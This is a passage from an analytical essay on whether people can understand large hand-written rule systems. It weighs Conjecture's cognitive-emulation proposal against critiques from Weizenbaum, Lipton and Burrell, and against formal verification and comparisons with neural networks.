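Several researchers discussed earlier dispute one of the premises. Compton and Jansen's work on expert explanations casts doubt on whether authors understand their own rules in general, since experts justify a rule only for the case in front of them. Heckerman and Horvitz deny that uncertain rules keep their meaning when combined. Naur denies that new programmers could recover the original understanding from the text alone.

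The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. Suppose that 100 people each write 60 rules, remember them perfectly, and document them so well that anybody could learn any of them. Nobody has yet learned all 6,000, and perhaps nobody has the time. The argument also needs the premise that the whole is small enough for one person to understand.

Defenders could reply that no single person needs to understand everything. Leahy and Alfour point out that engineers make aircraft and nuclear reactors astoundingly safe, and surely no engineer knows every part of a reactor in detail. This is a good reply, and large software teams also divide up their knowledge. But specialists can rely on one another only if they know how their parts interact, so the reply makes the defenders' argument depend more on the premise that parts keep their meaning when combined.

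### Weizenbaum, Lipton and Burrell

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked the argument at several points in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He observed that large teams write the biggest programs over many years, and that by the time a program is in use, most of the original programmers have left or moved on to other work, and no individual or small team understands its inner workings. This challenges the premise that people keep or can recover the original programmers' understanding.

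Weizenbaum also doubted that the original programmers understood much to begin with. In his view, most large programs are not based on a theory. Their programmers use rules of thumb that seem to work in the situations they foresee, and add further mechanisms from time to time. He counted his own ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, among these programs. A programmer may know what every line of such a program does without knowing why the whole thing works or when it will stop working.

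Weizenbaum feared that, as a result, organisations would make decisions with programs whose criteria nobody knew any longer, and that people would not dare to change those programs much in case they stopped working altogether. He concluded that the programs could then only grow. He argued from experience and examples, without measurements, and his conclusion was too strong. OpenSSL shrank when its new team cleaned it up, although that library is far smaller than the systems he had in mind.

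In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out that even if people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, they might not understand it until long after it has acted. This is one reply to the objection that people could work out any program if they had enough time.

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) addresses the conclusion that people understand the whole. Machine learning researchers often assume that rule lists and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton distinguishes two things they might mean by "interpretable". A model is simulatable if a person can work through all its calculations in a reasonable time to reach its prediction. It is decomposable if each part has a meaning that a person can grasp.

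A very small neural network can be simulatable. One with ten inputs, three units in the middle and one output has 37 adjustable numbers, and a patient person with a calculator could work out its answer in a few minutes. But most of those numbers would mean nothing to that person. In a list of several thousand rules, each rule makes sense, but nobody could work through them all in a reasonable time. Lipton concludes that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

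He also notes that the size of a model can differ greatly from the work needed for one prediction. Suppose a decision tree sorts every case with 15 yes-or-no questions. A person can follow any one case by answering them, but the full tree has 32,768 possible end points. Somebody could check one applicant's loan decision in a minute or two without learning which applicants the bank tends to refuse. Hayes-Roth's explanations have the same limitation, since they retrace one path at a time.

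Lipton's point is about what the words mean, and he did not test how long a rule list can be before people lose track. The limit must depend on the reader and on how much the rules interact. Anyone can understand a list of 1,000 postcodes and their delivery charges, for example, even though it is long.

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguishes three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque. Its owners may keep it secret, the people affected may not be able to read code, or even experts may be unable to understand how machine learning works at a useful scale. In the third case, the code may be clearly written and the data may be understandable, but the two interact in ways that people find very hard to follow. This difficulty goes beyond a program's length or number of authors.

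Programmers who write a spam filter's learning procedure may understand every line of it, but they do not write the criteria the filter uses to block messages. The procedure produces those criteria by giving thousands of words a weight according to how often they occur in unwanted email. The filter then blocks a message because of the combined weights of its words, whereas a person would recognise the message as a familiar kind of fraud.

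Burrell's argument applies to systems that learn, so it does not count against a rule base that people wrote entirely by hand. It does apply to cognitive emulation, which would still contain language models. Hand-written rules can also depend on data, though in a simpler way. The hospital's amiodarone reminder, for example, failed because a drug code had changed.

### Inspection, size limits and checking

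Defenders of written rules may reply that people can at least inspect, test and repair them one at a time. Leahy and Alfour imagine a hand-written recommendation program for Facebook, with a line that makes users from an ethnic minority 10 per cent less popular. A court could find the line, identify who wrote it, and clear everyone uninvolved. If a neural network had the same effect, the company could blame the algorithm.

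This is an advantage, and the one in which human authorship matters most, because authorship makes people accountable whether or not it helps them understand the system. But the court would find the line only because its purpose is obvious. Several rules about language, location and choice of music could have the same effect without mentioning ethnicity, and each rule's author might have had a harmless reason for it. Also, repairing one rule at a time is safe only when no other rule depends on the one being repaired.

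Developers could also limit a system's size. If they capped each group of rules separately, somebody would still have to work out how the groups interact. Capping the whole system avoids this problem but leaves some of the work to people. That trade-off may be sensible for a hospital or a court, although owners will be tempted to raise the cap each time users ask for something new.

Readable parts do not by themselves limit a system's abilities. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes an interview in which Leahy said he expected that somebody could make a cognitive emulation system superhumanly intelligent by "changing variables", with fatal results. The response also argues that if Conjecture kept its system locked away for safety, everybody else would have to trust that it was safe, just as with a black box.

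A third reply is that checking is often easier than creating. The same response describes a design in which one language model plans the work and specifies software components in plain English, and a person or another model builds them. People could then check each component against its description, much as a mathematician can check a proof they could not have discovered.

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, takes this idea furthest. A sorting program may be long and ingenious, but its specification is short: the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. Once somebody has proved that the program meets it, users can rely on the result without understanding the code. Such proofs work well for Lehman's S-type programs. Lehman pointed out that a payroll program has no complete specification, so a proof can cover only some of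 what people want from it.

Partial proofs are still useful. The shop could require that no customer who qualifies for a 20 per cent discount gets less, and a checker would find that the three discount rules violate this. The manager could then see that something was wrong without knowing the order in which the rules fire. But somebody has to think of the requirement first, and trouble often comes from requirements that people forget to state.

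Leahy and Alfour also want AI systems to review code, once developers have made them reliable enough. An AI could read thousands of rules and tell a maintainer which ones affect a given case. Relying on a neural network to explain hand-written rules is a little awkward for someone who chose the rules to avoid neural networks. The maintainer can at least run the program to check the AI's predictions, though not its guesses about why people wrote the rules.

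### More understandable than a neural network

Most defenders would probably fall back on the claim that hand-written systems may be hard to understand, but neural networks are harder. Leahy and Alfour say that, bad as Oracle's database is, its programmers can read the code and test small parts of it separately, while AI developers have "a huge blob of numbers" that they cannot look inside.

The comparison is right on the whole but somewhat overstated. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside a neural network, and Leahy and Alfour compare this to genetics, where scientists know what a few mutations do but cannot interpret most of the genome. They also complain that improving a network's result on one test often makes others worse in unpredictable ways. By their own account, changing one line of Oracle's code also causes thousands of tests to fail, but Oracle's programmers can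 at least trace a failure to particular lines and settings, even if it takes weeks.

A fair comparison should also be between systems that do the same job equally well. Leahy and Alfour acknowledge this difficulty with an example from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took a lot of specialised human work. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is much stronger and "in some sense" simpler. If the only hand-written program that people can follow plays worse, its owner has to decide how much skill to give up for a program people can understand. For some tasks, such as recognising a face in a photograph, nobody has written rules that work nearly as well as a trained network.

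Even a fair comparison would only establish which system people understand better. Suppose that researchers tested maintainers on a rule base and a neural network that performed equally well, with 100 questions of each kind:

| Correct answers | Rule base | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What will the system do in this new case? | 70 | 40 |
| What else will this change affect? | 45 | 10 |

These numbers are invented, but results like them would give an owner a good reason to choose the rule base. They would not justify the maintainers' trust in their own judgement about changes, because that judgement would be wrong more often than right. The maintainers would not understand the rule base, even though it would be more understandable than a neural network.

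The two claims matter for different decisions. Someone choosing between designs needs the comparison, while someone approving a change needs to know how often the maintainers' predictions are right. The accuracy required depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A shop can refund a customer who paid too much, so it might accept maintainers who are right nine times out of ten, but a hospital should not accept that for a rule about drug doses.
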